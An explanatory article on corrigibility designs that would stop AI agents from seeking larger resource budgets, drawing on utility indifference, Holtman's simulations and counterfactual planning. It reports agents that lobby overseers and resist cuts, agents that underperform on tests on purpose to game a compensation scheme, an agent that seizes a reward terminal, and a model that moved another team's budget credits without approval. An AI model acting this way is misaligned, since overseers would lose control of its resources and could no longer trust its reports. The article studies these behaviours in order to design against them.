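# Designs that make an agent indifferent to the size of its resource budget

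## Why does an agent want a larger budget, and what would it mean not to care?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running a search, reading a file or calling a tool, and checks the result of each before continuing. Nearly every agent works under a budget, which limits the computing time, money, tool calls or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) it may use. The people in charge set this limit because compute costs money, other jobs need the same machines, and restricting an agent's resources also restricts how much damage it can do.

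An agent with a larger budget usually does better at its task, so it has a reason to try to increase its budget. It might request more than the job needs, overstate how close it is to finishing, or take someone else's allowance. Researchers have proposed several designs that could remove this reason while the agent still makes good use of whatever it gets. Most of them come from work on two related problems, agents that resist a shutdown button and agents that resist a change to their reward, so they often have to be adapted to apply to budgets. The adaptation is fairly natural, since shutting an agent down is close to cutting its remaining budget to zero.

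A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, given what it has observed and how much of its budget is left. Reward is the number that the designers assign to what happens, and the score is the total reward over a task. Because the score depends partly on luck, agents compare policies by expected score, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Saying that an agent "wants" a larger budget means that, under the policy with the highest expected score, the agent gives something up to get one.

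The overseer is whoever is in charge of the agent. The grant is the total amount of a resource that the overseer has allotted to the agent for a task, adjusted for any later additions or cuts. The balance is the grant minus what the agent has spent. Slack is budget beyond what the agent has now.

### What slack is worth

Write V(b) for the best expected score that any policy can reach with a budget of b:

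V(b) = the maximum of E[score of π], over all policies π that spend at most b

V never falls as b rises. Every policy that spends at most 10 units also spends at most 20, so the list of policies open to the richer agent contains the whole list open to the poorer one, and the best entry on the longer list cannot be worse. Put less formally, an agent with too much can leave the rest alone. (This assumes that surplus budget costs nothing to hold and that nobody treats the agent differently for holding it. It also concerns the best policy. A clumsy agent with more time can talk itself out of a right answer.)

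The value of s extra units is V(b + s) − V(b), which is never negative. When it is positive, the agent has a reason to acquire the extra units by any means that sacrifices less value than they add.

For real systems, the value of slack is often positive. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents' success rate on cyber-security tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of their token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. More tokens therefore keep helping until success nears its ceiling, but each equal gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. AISI has since run frontier models with large budgets on mathematics, software engineering, academic and healthcare tasks too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from the same work that newer models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. If that continues, the value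 of slack will grow as agents improve. These results only approximate V, because the agents tested may fall short of the best possible policy.

Two invented examples make the incentive concrete. Their numbers are illustrations and measure no real system.

In the search task, an agent has to find something, and every 10 units of budget give it an even chance of finding it if it has not done so yet. Then V(b) = 1 − 0.5^(b/10), so V(10) = 0.50 and V(20) = 0.75. The agent starts with a grant of 10. It may spend 1 unit on an "ask", a request to the overseer that brings 10 more units with probability 1/2. If the ask works, the agent has a balance of 19, and if it fails, a balance of 9. The expected score after asking is

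(V(19) + V(9)) / 2 = (0.732 + 0.464) / 2 = 0.598

against 0.50 for simply getting on with the job. So an ordinary agent asks, and it is not a close call. The ask would pay at any chance of success above about 13%, and at even odds the agent would spend up to 4 of its 10 units on it. Nor would a more generous overseer cure the habit. One ask multiplies the agent's chance of failure by about 0.80 whatever the balance it starts from, so an agent with a grant of 100 would ask as well, although it has almost nothing left to gain.

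In the foreseen cut example, an agent has a grant of 10 units, but the overseer may cut it to 5, with probability q, after the agent has chosen its plan. A slow plan scores 1 with 10 units and 0 with 5, and a quick plan scores 0.6 either way. The slow plan's expected score is 1 − q, so an ordinary agent picks it only if q is below 0.4.

Picking the quick plan when a cut is likely is prudent, and no overseer would object to it. The problem is that the agent also has a stake in what the overseer decides. A guarantee against the cut would raise its expected score to 1, a gain of q when q is below 0.4 and of 0.4 when q is higher. The agent would sacrifice any amount of score smaller than that gain to secure the guarantee, and it could do so by pleading with the overseer or delaying the message that announces the cut.

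### Does this hold for agents in general?

One search task is weak evidence about agents in general. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that capable AI systems with almost any goal would find it useful to keep running, protect their goals and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this argument into the thesis of "instrumental convergence". In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis.

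Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent splits its pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has put there. It can always do nothing. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total. Extra resources can only add to the list of possible actions, so they never make the agent worse off. V never falls for the same reason.

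Suppose an agent does not value the state of some region at all, but can act there in a way that returns all the resources it uses and a bit extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". If the cheap lunch uses only resources that a best strategy leaves idle, then some best strategy includes it. If the proceeds make possible a plan elsewhere that beats everything the agent could do without them, then every best strategy extracts resources from the region. An agent that cares a little about the region still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region, by its own values.

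They illustrate this with a toy world made of bits. The agent scores points for 1s in the regions it values. It can burn a bit for one unit of energy, which ruins that bit permanently, or spend one unit of energy to flip another bit to 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it does not value.

For an agent on a budget, the unvalued region might be the ledger in which the overseer records the grant. An agent that places no value on the state of the ledger will change it if doing so takes few resources. An agent that assigns a small penalty to the change, say 0.05, will still ask for a larger budget in the search task, because asking gains 0.098. The comparison is only approximate, because the model of unvalued regions is deterministic, while a request for more budget fails half the time.

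*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) accounts for chance by describing an agent's situation as the set of lotteries over outcomes that it could bring about. If one set contains another, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse with the larger set, though it may do no better. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others does strictly better with it, and will accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might enlarge the set in this way, but grants that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to suppose that they help with any goal. Real choices also tend to open some options and close others, so the theorem ranks few of them.

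In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that results of this kind prove much less than their readers suppose. He splits instrumental convergence into two claims, first that things such as money or power would help with a wide range of goals, and second that a wide range of agents will actually pursue them. The theorems mostly support the first claim, and the second does not follow from it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not need a theorem to show that an agent with no concern for humans would treat them badly. Designers choose how much weight each region gets, and could give a lot to the one containing humans. They could also bound the agent's utility, make the agent averse to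 risk or add moral constraints, and the theorems do not show that these repairs would fail.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises another objection to a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, the theorem is that if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world, at least as many shuffles favour keeping options open as favour closing them. Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do with shuffled ones.

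The point about shuffled rewards mostly doesn't apply to budgets. V(b) describes one agent with one known objective, and asking for more budget serves that objective, so nobody has to count possible goals. Thorstad is also arguing about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, for which he rightly demands a strong argument. The claim that a coding agent will pad its request for tokens is much smaller. Even so, an agent may not pursue a larger budget just because it would be useful. An agent that cares only about its score would pursue it, but AI companies train language models to respect many other things.

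Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, give some idea of how wide the gap is. They gave ten language models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that in most versions broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. The models took the shortcut more often when it was useful. Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210, and in versions where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. In one run with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's budget without the required finance approval. GPT-5.5, with the same route blocked, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

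A rate of 5% fits Thorstad's point that useful things often go unpursued. It is thin comfort to anyone who plans to train agents harder on their scores, because whatever held most of these models back was presumably something other than the score. (The tasks were also short and simplified, and the experiment recorded what the models did, which leaves their reasons open.)

Thorstad also asks whether the danger is durable or whether a simple technical repair would remove it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought in 2016 that nobody yet knew how to remove such incentives reliably, and cited Armstrong (2010) and Soares and colleagues (2015) as early progress. For budgets, we can examine this question one design at a time, once we know what a repaired agent should look like.

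### Four ways not to want more

Two tests help distinguish the possibilities. The first checks whether the agent will accept a small penalty in exchange for more budget. The second gives it more budget with no penalty and checks whether its score rises. An ordinary agent in the search task accepts the penalty, and its expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when it gets 20 units.

An indifferent agent gives up nothing to raise or lower its budget, yet uses whatever budget it has. It doesn't ask for more, because asking uses up a unit. If someone gives it 20 units anyway, it searches with all 20 and reaches 0.75, as the ordinary agent does. The designs aim for this limited kind of indifference. If asking used no units, an indifferent agent might ask or not, since its objective favors neither choice. It may also still try to get unmetered resources, which help with the task but don't count against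 the budget.

An insensitive agent behaves the same whatever its budget is. One that always stops after 10 units scores 0.50 whether it is granted 10 or 20, so the overseer's extra units go to waste. Many current agents seem to behave roughly this way. *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, by Ramp, a company that sells spend-management software, reports that coding agents with a tool for requesting more budget never used it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between how strong an agent is and how well it tracks its budget. Insensitivity does not imply safety, since an agent that makes the same request at every budget out of habit is also insensitive.

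An agent is satisfied when its task needs no more. If the thing it is looking for always turns up within 10 units, V is flat from 10 onwards and asking for more wastes a unit. This satisfaction depends on the task, so the agent may want more for its next one. Telling the agent to settle for a good enough score, an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to Herbert Simon in 1956, does not guarantee satisfaction. An agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.5 has no reason to avoid asking for more, which has an expected score of 0.598. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that building a powerful second agent to do the work is also a sure way to reach a threshold.

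An agent that is averse to a larger budget will give something up to have a smaller one, so the overseer has only replaced an agent that manipulates the budget upwards with one that manipulates it downwards. Suppose the designers deduct 0.03 from the agent's score for every unit in its grant, whether or not it spends the unit. With 10 units it nets 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, and with 20 units it nets 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The agent now has a reason to resist a top-up, perhaps by claiming that the job is nearly done.

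An agent that is indifferent to the size of its budget must therefore meet two requirements. Within a given budget, it must prefer plans with higher expected scores, or it will waste its resources. But it must not sacrifice anything to get a larger budget, even though its best expected score would be higher with one. An ordinary agent meets the first requirement but not the second, because it uses expected score to choose both between plans and between budgets. A design for indifference has to separate these two choices.

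An agent can be indifferent to the level of its budget without being indifferent to changes in it, and vice versa. Indifference to the level means that an agent choosing at the outset between a grant of 10 and a grant of 20 would give up nothing to get the 20. Indifference to changes means that an agent already at work would give up nothing to bring about or prevent an addition or a cut. If somebody compensates an agent for every later cut, it has no reason to resist cuts, but it may still lobby for a large grant before work begins. An agent with no preference between a fixed 5 and a fixed 10 may still fight hard against a cut halfway through a slow plan, because the cut would ruin work it has already spent resources on.

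An agent can also be indifferent to uncertainty, meaning that the chance of a budget change does not affect its choice of plan. In the foreseen cut, such an agent picks the slow plan whatever q is. At q = 0.5, the slow plan has an expected score of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the quick plan. At q = 0.9, the slow plan's expected score is only 0.1. An overseer who wants the agent to leave the budget decision alone does not need this kind of indifference and would usually be better off without it, because an agent can prepare for a cut without trying to prevent it.

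## Can an agent be compensated so that a budget change leaves it no better or worse off?

An overseer can remove an agent's stake in its budget by adjusting the agent's reward after every change. After a cut, the overseer adds reward equal to the resulting drop in the agent's expected score, and after an increase, it subtracts reward equal to the rise. This compensatory reward is only a number added to the agent's score, so granting it uses none of the budget. An agent that maximises the corrected score gains nothing by resisting a cut or seeking an increase.

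The idea began with a thought experiment in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Nobody fully understands an AI's motives, so a guard stands ready to blow it up with explosives at the first hint of rebellion. A clever AI that meant to rebel would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. If it did not care whether the explosives went off, it would most likely leave them alone, because taking control of them would add a step that could fail.

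The simplest way to make the AI not care would be to give its own destruction the same utility as a successful rebellion. (Utility is the number by which the AI ranks whole histories of the world.) But the designers would have to know how much utility the AI assigns to rebellion, and if they knew that, they could just set it to zero. Armstrong's method does without this knowledge. The designers wire the explosives to a chance event X, which comes out as 0 or 1. Among all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X, let U₀ be the average utility of those in which X comes out as 0, and U₁ the average of those in which it comes out as 1, both weighted by probability. The designers then replace the AI's utility function u with a new one, v:

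v = u, if X comes out as 0

v = u − U₁ + U₀, if X comes out as 1

Both groups of worlds now average U₀, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds. Armstrong proves that the AI makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of a 1. Within each group, the value of every world has shifted by the same amount, so the AI still prefers the better worlds to the worse ones. A budget design likewise needs to separate the choice of budget from the choice of plan.

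Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay fixed and partly to avoid dividing zero by zero. That would happen if the AI worked out in advance that X could not be 0, because U₀ would then be an average over worlds with a total probability of zero. But overseers set budgets by looking at how the work is going and what else needs the money, and an agent can often predict a cut.

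### Settling up at the moment of change

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a version that copes with changes the agent can foresee, because the calculation starts from the situation just after the change. Suppose an agent pursues one reward, R, up to some moment and another, R′, from then on. Just after the switch it receives a single payment:

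C = V*(R) − V(R′)

The payment is V*(R) − V(R′), where V*(R) is the highest expected value the agent could have achieved if R had stayed in force, and V(R′) is its expected value under R′, given how it will behave.

Their Theorem 17 describes how an agent with this payment behaves. Until the change, it does whatever is best under the old reward, as if no change were coming. After the change, it does whatever is best under the new reward. The proof of the first claim is that the agent expects the new reward plus the payment, and the payment subtracts the expected value of the new reward, so only the best expected value of the old reward remains. The second claim holds because the agent already has the payment after the change, and adding the same number to the value of every plan does not alter which plan is best.

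Their running example is a robot that works at a concert, first at the door and later at the bar. At the door it gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and loses a point if a spot check catches a mistake. At the bar it gains a point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband. A robot that simply adds up its points gives everybody a wristband, which earns about 0.99 points per person, against about 0.50 for judging honestly. With a compensatory reward between the two jobs, the robot ignores the points it could earn at the bar when deciding who gets a wristband. It goes back to judging people by their looks, and later serves everyone who has a wristband. The wristbands work rather like a budget that the robot sets for itself, since each one lets it score more later.

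Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem covers changes of reward, but a change of budget usually leaves the reward the same. To apply the theorem to budgets, we can make the reward depend on the budget. Under a grant of 10 units, for example, the reward counts only what the agent finds with its first 10 units. Raising the grant to 20 then changes the reward to one that counts what the agent finds with its first 20, so the theorem applies.

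In the search task, a successful request for a top-up leaves the agent with a balance of 19. Without the top-up, the balance would be 9, because asking uses one unit whether or not it succeeds. The correction is therefore V(9) − V(19) = 0.464 − 0.732 = −0.268, which brings the agent's total to 0.464. If the request fails, no correction is needed, and the total is also 0.464. Doing the task without asking is worth 0.50, so the agent does not ask.

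| What happens | Balance | Chance of success | Correction | Total by the agent's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not ask | 10 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| It asks and the overseer refuses | 9 | 0.464 | 0 | 0.464 |
| It asks and the overseer agrees | 19 | 0.732 | −0.268 | 0.464 |
| The overseer adds 10 units unasked | 20 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0.500 |
| The overseer takes 5 units away | 5 | 0.293 | +0.207 | 0.500 |

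If extra units arrive, the agent uses all of them, because the deduction is fixed and leaving units idle would not reduce it. With 19 units it finds what it is searching for 73% of the time, the same as an ordinary agent. In the last two rows the agent's total stays at 0.500, so it would give up nothing to bring about the top-up or prevent the cut.

The correction does not stop an agent from lobbying over its first grant, because there is no earlier budget to measure a change from. An overseer can fix this by setting a baseline before the agent can influence it and treating any departure from that baseline as a change.

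### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a correction of this kind in a simulation. (An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people correct it.) Holtman's agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars or do nothing. Alternatively, it can build 9 petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for hastening or delaying a public decision to end petrol car production. If the agent never lobbies, people reach that decision at the end of step 6 and press a button. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 before the press and −2 after it, and each electric car earns 1 throughout. Rewards count for 10% less with each later step.

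Without a correction, the agent obeys the button once people have pressed it, but lobbies beforehand to delay the press. It does so even when each act of lobbying delays the press by only a tenth of a step. When each act delays it by two steps or more, people never get to press the button during the factory's life. The agent lobbies only because it earns 20 per step before the press and 10 per step after it, so it gains more from the delay than it loses by giving up one petrol car.

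Holtman first tried to remove the incentive by hand, raising the reward for each electric car built after the button press. At 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the agent still lobbied for a later press. At 2.0 it stopped lobbying, and at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Only 2.0 works, because it makes the reward for 10 electric cars after the press equal to the reward for 10 petrol cars before it. The designers would have to build in this exact figure before the agent starts. If people waited to choose the figure until they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over the figure instead.

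An overseer who deducted a fixed amount from the agent's score for extra budget would have the same problem. In the search task, 10 more units raise the agent's chance of success by 0.35 when it has 5 left, by 0.25 when it has 10 left, and by 0.125 when it has 20 left. A flat deduction of 0.25 per top-up therefore makes the agent indifferent only when it has 10 left. With 5 left, it would ask for a top-up, and with 20 left, it would sacrifice score to avoid one, perhaps by hiding that it is struggling. Even a schedule of deductions set in advance would soon be wrong, because the value of another 10 units changes whenever the agent learns something about its task. For example, an agent may need only 2 more units after finding a strong lead, or 30 after losing its best one.

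So the correction has to be calculated when the change happens, from the situation at that moment. Holtman credits this insight to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which describes an agent that maximises one utility function before a transition and another after it, and gains no utility by blocking or encouraging the transition. Designers do not need to know the correction beforehand, because they can program the agent to calculate it when the change happens.

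Holtman's correction compensates the agent so that it is no better or worse off when people press the button. The agent receives the value it would have obtained from carrying on as before, minus the value it can obtain under the new reward. With the correction, the agent no longer lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compared, from 0.2 to 5 steps per act. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on.

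Holtman also proves the result for a wide class of simulated worlds, provided, among other conditions, that nothing in the world corrupts the agent's reward function. The proof and the simulation support each other well, but both concern an ideal planner. Holtman's agent predicts the future by running an exact copy of its world, so it calculates both values in its correction without error, whereas an agent on a real task has to estimate them.

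### The price of not preparing

An agent that acts before a change as if none were coming will not prepare for one. In the foreseen cut, the overseer halves the grant with probability q after the agent has chosen between the slow plan and the quick one. If the compensated agent picks the slow plan, it scores 1 when there is no cut. When there is a cut, it scores 0 and receives a correction of 1 − 0 = 1, so its total is still 1. The slow plan is therefore worth 1 to it at every q, and the quick plan is worth 0.6.

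The compensated agent therefore always picks the slow plan, which gives its overseer, who cares about finished work, an expected score of 1 − q. This is the best available score when q is below 0.4. Above 0.4, the overseer's expected score is q − 0.4 lower than it would be with an agent that hedges. When q is 0.9, for example, the slow plan's expected score is 0.1, while hedging would give 0.6. The agent knows the odds when it chooses the slow plan, because the design changes only what it gains by acting on its beliefs, not the beliefs themselves.

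The factory agent made the same kind of mistake. In one simulation, Holtman let it stop production for a step to install equipment that would double its output of petrol cars. It did so even in step 6, just before the press, and never built a car with the new equipment. It also turned down an improvement that would have doubled its output of electric cars, although it would build only electric cars after the press. In another run, an event would wreck the electric line at step 10 unless the agent prevented it at step 3 by building one car fewer. The uncorrected agent took this precaution, but the corrected one did not and built nothing from step 10 on.

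To stop the agent from wrecking the electric line, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies if the agent lets its prospects after the button press fall below a set minimum. The penalty does not depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby them, and with it the agent protected the line. An overseer could likewise penalise any plan that would score less than 0.5 after a cut. In the foreseen cut, the agent would then always pick the quick plan. This raises the expected score by 0.5 at q = 0.9 but lowers it by 0.3 at q = 0.1, where the slow plan would have scored 0.9. Such a penalty is worth having if the loss it prevents would be severe and it otherwise lowers the expected score only slightly.

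Another possibility is to give the agent only part of the correction. Holtman tried a 90% correction, which gave the factory agent enough foresight to avoid one bad investment, but also a weak incentive to lobby. Partial compensation works poorly for the foreseen cut. At q = 0.9 and 90% compensation, the slow plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 to the agent, so the agent still does not hedge. It switches to the quick plan only when the overseer lowers compensation below about 56%. At that point, a guarantee against the cut would raise the agent's total from 0.6 to 1, the same gain of 0.4 that an uncompensated agent would get.

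The numbers here are invented, but the difficulty is general. If an agent maximises the expected value of a single number, and its designers have fixed in advance what each plan is worth to it with and without a cut, it cannot both change plans according to the odds of a cut and be indifferent to those odds. Suppose it strictly prefers the slow plan when no cut is coming, but switches to the quick plan when a cut is likely. If the switch leaves it worse off than it was without the threat, it would give something up to remove the threat. The designers could make up the difference by adding a bonus whenever a cut happens under the quick plan, but the agent would then do best if the cut were certain, and would have a reason to provoke it.

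The overseer can anticipate cuts so that the agent doesn't have to. If a cut is 90% likely, the overseer can make it at once, before the agent chooses a plan. With only 5 units, the agent picks the quick plan and scores 0.6. It receives a correction of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which keeps its total at 1, so it has no reason to resist the early cut. If the money turns up, the overseer can return the units. This approach has little downside, but it works only for cuts that the overseer knows about. If only the agent has noticed that funds are running out, it gains nothing by saying so.

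### What the correction depends on

The designers have to define the event that triggers compensation. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong limits the agent's indifference to the kinds of update that its designers have programmed it to accept. For a budget, the natural trigger is a new figure in the overseer's ledger. But if the agent's grant is in dollars and the supplier halves the price of computing time, the agent can buy twice as much computing time with no change in the ledger. This triggers no compensation, so an agent that is indifferent to the size of its grant may still lobby for lower prices.

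The correction also does not cancel benefits that come from the act of changing the budget, as opposed to the change itself. Holtman gave the factory agent two more actions, one that pressed the button and one that disabled it. When either action reduced car production in that step by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When either action raised production by 1%, the agent took one of them, even though it was indifferent to the button itself. In the search task, asking for more budget lowers the agent's expected score by 0.036. If overseers tend to answer a request with a hint worth more than 0.036, the compensated agent will ask for more budget to get the hint.

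When asking has no downside and gives it no information, the compensated agent might ask or not. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) breaks such ties with a constant bonus for accepting updates. The agent can reject updates that arrive through designated channels, but its goal makes rejecting worth no more than accepting, so the bonus makes accepting the better choice. The agent also cares only about immediate reward, which it receives when it selects an action, before carrying it out. For a budget, the bonus would go to an agent that leaves the overseer's decision in force. The bonus must not depend on the number of cuts, or the agent could collect more by provoking them.

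Defining "without the change" can be harder. If the budget exists only as a scoring rule, the agent can simply work out what it would have scored under the old rule. But if the overseer enforces a cut by switching off machines, the designers have to specify a hypothetical world in which the agent kept its old budget. *All the indifference designs*, a survey of such proposals, distinguishes two versions of that world: one in which nobody presses the button, and one in which somebody presses it but it fails to work. It warns that people may behave very differently in the two cases, which gives the agent different expectations.

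Suppose an agent with 10 units expects a score of 0.5 if the overseer never orders a cut. If the overseer orders one and the system ignores the order, the agent expects only 0.4, because the overseer will interrupt the work to find out what went wrong. A correction based on the failed order sets the agent's total after a real cut to 0.4 as well. The agent does not care whether the order takes effect, but it would still give up as much as 0.1 to stop the overseer from issuing it.

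The correction also depends on where the calculation starts. In the search task, the correction for a successful ask starts from the 9 units the agent would have had without the top-up. If the overseer started from the original 10, the correction would be V(10) − V(19) = −0.232, which would refund the unit spent on asking. An ask that was sure to succeed would then leave the agent's total at 0.50, so the agent would have no reason to hold back from asking. Holtman found a similar error in an earlier formula adapted from the work of Soares and colleagues. The calculation started one step before the press, which gave the factory agent an unearned bonus of 36. An agent with enough lobbying power lobbied for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner.

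Another version of that formula led the agent to accept a bad bet. Holtman let the agent bet a step's production at double or nothing, after building a small arm that would press the button if the agent lost. When the button was pressed, the formula gave the agent the reward it could have expected without a press. But the button stayed unpressed only when the agent won, so a loss was rewarded as much as a win, and the agent took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. An agent on a budget could try something similar by pursuing a project unlikely to succeed and arranging for a budget cut if it fails. Holtman's correction starts from the situation after the bet, with any loss already counted, so the agent judges the bet by its odds alone.

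Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that if the agent's model of the world differs from the truth, the designers must calculate the correction using the agent's model. The agent acts on what it believes, so if it overrates the value of extra units and the correction contains the same mistake, the errors cancel and it stays indifferent. It can stop being indifferent when the overseer's estimate differs from its own. In the search task, the agent asks again if the deduction falls short of its expected gain by more than 0.072, and any shortfall would be enough if asking carried no penalty.

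An overseer would probably estimate the two values from success rates on earlier tasks, but averages predict individual tasks poorly. An agent will request more budget if it can tell that the extra would help its current task by more than the standard deduction, and will avoid top-ups if it has nearly finished and would gain less than the deduction. Using the agent's own estimates would solve this if the overseer could obtain them. However, language-model agents do not usually make an explicit forecast of their score, and Lin and colleagues' finding that stronger agents are not much better at tracking their budgets gives little reason to trust a forecast produced on request.

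The agent also has an incentive to distort the estimates. The deduction after a top-up is larger the better the agent expects to do with the new budget, so the agent gains by looking worse than it is, provided that it need not actually do worse. Holtman found a case of this, which he calls virtual self-sabotage. The factory agent could build a device that would hold up electric car production if it detected that the agent was running on the plain after-press reward. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent's reward function always includes the correction. But it does go off in the calculation of what the agent could earn after the press, which reduces the amount subtracted from the agent's reward. The agent lobbied for an earlier press to benefit from this smaller deduction.

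Holtman closed the loophole by changing the calculation so that the imagined agent has the same reward function as the real one and no device can tell them apart. An agent can exploit the equivalent loophole for budgets without any special device. If the overseer estimates V(19) from test runs, an agent that can recognise a test can do badly in it on purpose. Suppose its test results suggest a success rate of 0.55 with 19 units, when the true rate is 0.732. The deduction for a top-up then shrinks from 0.268 to 0.086. Asking for one becomes worth 0.555 on average, compared with 0.50 for getting on with the job, so the agent asks.

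## What if the agent plans as though its grant could not change?

Compensation adjusts an agent's reward, but a designer can instead change which futures the agent plans for. If none of them includes a larger grant, asking for one only wastes a unit.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) turns this into a general method. The agent learns how the world responds to its actions and uses this to build a planning model, which its designers deliberately make different from the real world. The agent finds the action with the highest expected score in the planning model, then performs it in the real world. One of Holtman's simplest examples is an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never starts a project that would take longer than that to raise its score, because its planning model ends before then.

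Holtman argues that the design still works when the agent knows its grant can change, because only the imagined agent in the planning model pursues a high score. The real agent carries out whichever action scores best in that model. It may predict a cut in its grant with perfect accuracy, but it does not use the prediction to choose its action.

### Holding the grant fixed

Holtman's input-terminal agent is the design closest to the budget case. People use a terminal to set this agent's reward function and to replace it later. If the agent plans with an accurate model, it has a strong reason to seize the terminal. In Holtman's example, it can spend a step making 10 paperclips, for a reward of 10, or entering a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000. Even a 1% chance of beating the people who guard the terminal is then enough to make it start a fight. Holtman removes this reason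 by changing the planning model so that the current reward function scores every future step. Under that model, entering the huge reward function adds no reward and uses up a step that could have made 10 paperclips.

Holtman calls a planning agent indifferent to a variable if forcing that variable to any value leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged. If U is the expected utility in the planning model, and U_D is the expected utility after somebody overwrites the variable with D, the condition is

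U = U_D, for every D

This is guaranteed to hold for a variable the agent can affect if no causal path runs from the agent's actions, through that variable, to its score. In the input-terminal agent's planning model, all future signals from the terminal meet this condition.

Holtman wrote this for changes to the reward signal, but the grant can take the signal's place. In the planning model, the grant stays at today's value, G, whatever the agent or the overseer does, and the balance at any later step is G minus what the agent has spent by then. When the real grant changes, the agent builds a new planning model with the new figure and plans again. Overwriting tomorrow's grant with 0 or 1,000 changes nothing in the planning model, so the agent is indifferent to all future grants. It is not indifferent to G itself, which limits how much it can spend, so it makes good use of a larger grant once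 it has one.

In the agent's planning model for the search task, asking for more units reduces its balance from 10 to 9, even if the overseer agrees. Its expected score would fall from 0.50 to 0.464, so the agent does not ask. If the overseer adds 10 units anyway, the agent plans again and searches with all 20.

The design also makes the agent indifferent to its first grant, which compensation does only if somebody sets a baseline. An agent that has no grant yet plans as though it will never get one, so every plan scores 0 and it gains nothing by lobbying. It also gains nothing by giving the overseer a careful estimate of what the job needs.

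### Why the grant and not the balance

If the planning model froze the balance, the agent would plan as though spending did not reduce it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has 10 units and time for ten tries at finding something. An ordinary try takes 1 unit and succeeds 6.7% of the time, so ten tries give a 50% chance of success. A premium try takes 5 units and succeeds 10% of the time. With the balance frozen at 10, the agent plans ten premium tries, expecting a 65% chance of success. It runs out after two, so its actual chance is 19%. Planning again after the first try does not help, because the agent then has 5 units and assumes that it will always have 5. If the model freezes only the grant, spending still reduces the balance, so the agent compares ten ordinary tries with two premium ones and chooses the ordinary ones.

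A balance falls when the agent spends and when the overseer makes a cut. The agent has to keep track of its spending and should have no stake in the cut, and freezing the grant separates the two. (It does leave the agent with a reason to seek refunds, or to have somebody under-record what it has spent, since recorded spending still reduces the balance in the planning model.)

Holtman's safety-interlock agent has a stop button, but the model it plans with leaves out the stop. In that model, people can press the button but nothing happens, so the agent has no direct reason to keep them from pressing it. The agent also stops automatically after a set number of steps, which amounts to a time budget, and the planning model leaves out that limit too.

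Leaving the limit out of the agent's planning model makes sense for an emergency stop, which should be rare and leaves the agent nothing to decide afterwards. But an agent will often reach a spending cap, and the overseer wants finished work before it does. The slow plan needs 10 units and the quick plan needs only 5. An agent with no cap in its planning model picks the slow plan whatever its grant, so with a grant of 5 it runs out halfway and scores 0. An agent that freezes its grant at 5 picks the quick plan and scores 0.6. Leaving out the cap removes the wish for a larger budget by making the agent insensitive to the size of its budget.

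### The same behaviour as a compensated agent

Holtman reports that the input-terminal agent behaves exactly like a compensated agent he described a year earlier in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020). The two behave alike because a compensated agent ranks its plans as though no change were coming, and the input-terminal agent produces the same rankings directly.

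The planning agent therefore also fails to prepare for cuts. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to civil servants who keep approving solar-panel subsidies until the policy changes, although they may know that the subsidies have failed. Project teams in large companies do something similar when they list cancellation as a risk and then declare it out of scope. They can then plan as though their budget, deadline and goals were fixed, and the best plan under those assumptions spends nothing on lobbying upper management. Holtman sees this blindness as a way to keep management in control, which seems right, but he adds that his agent's blindness is too complete.

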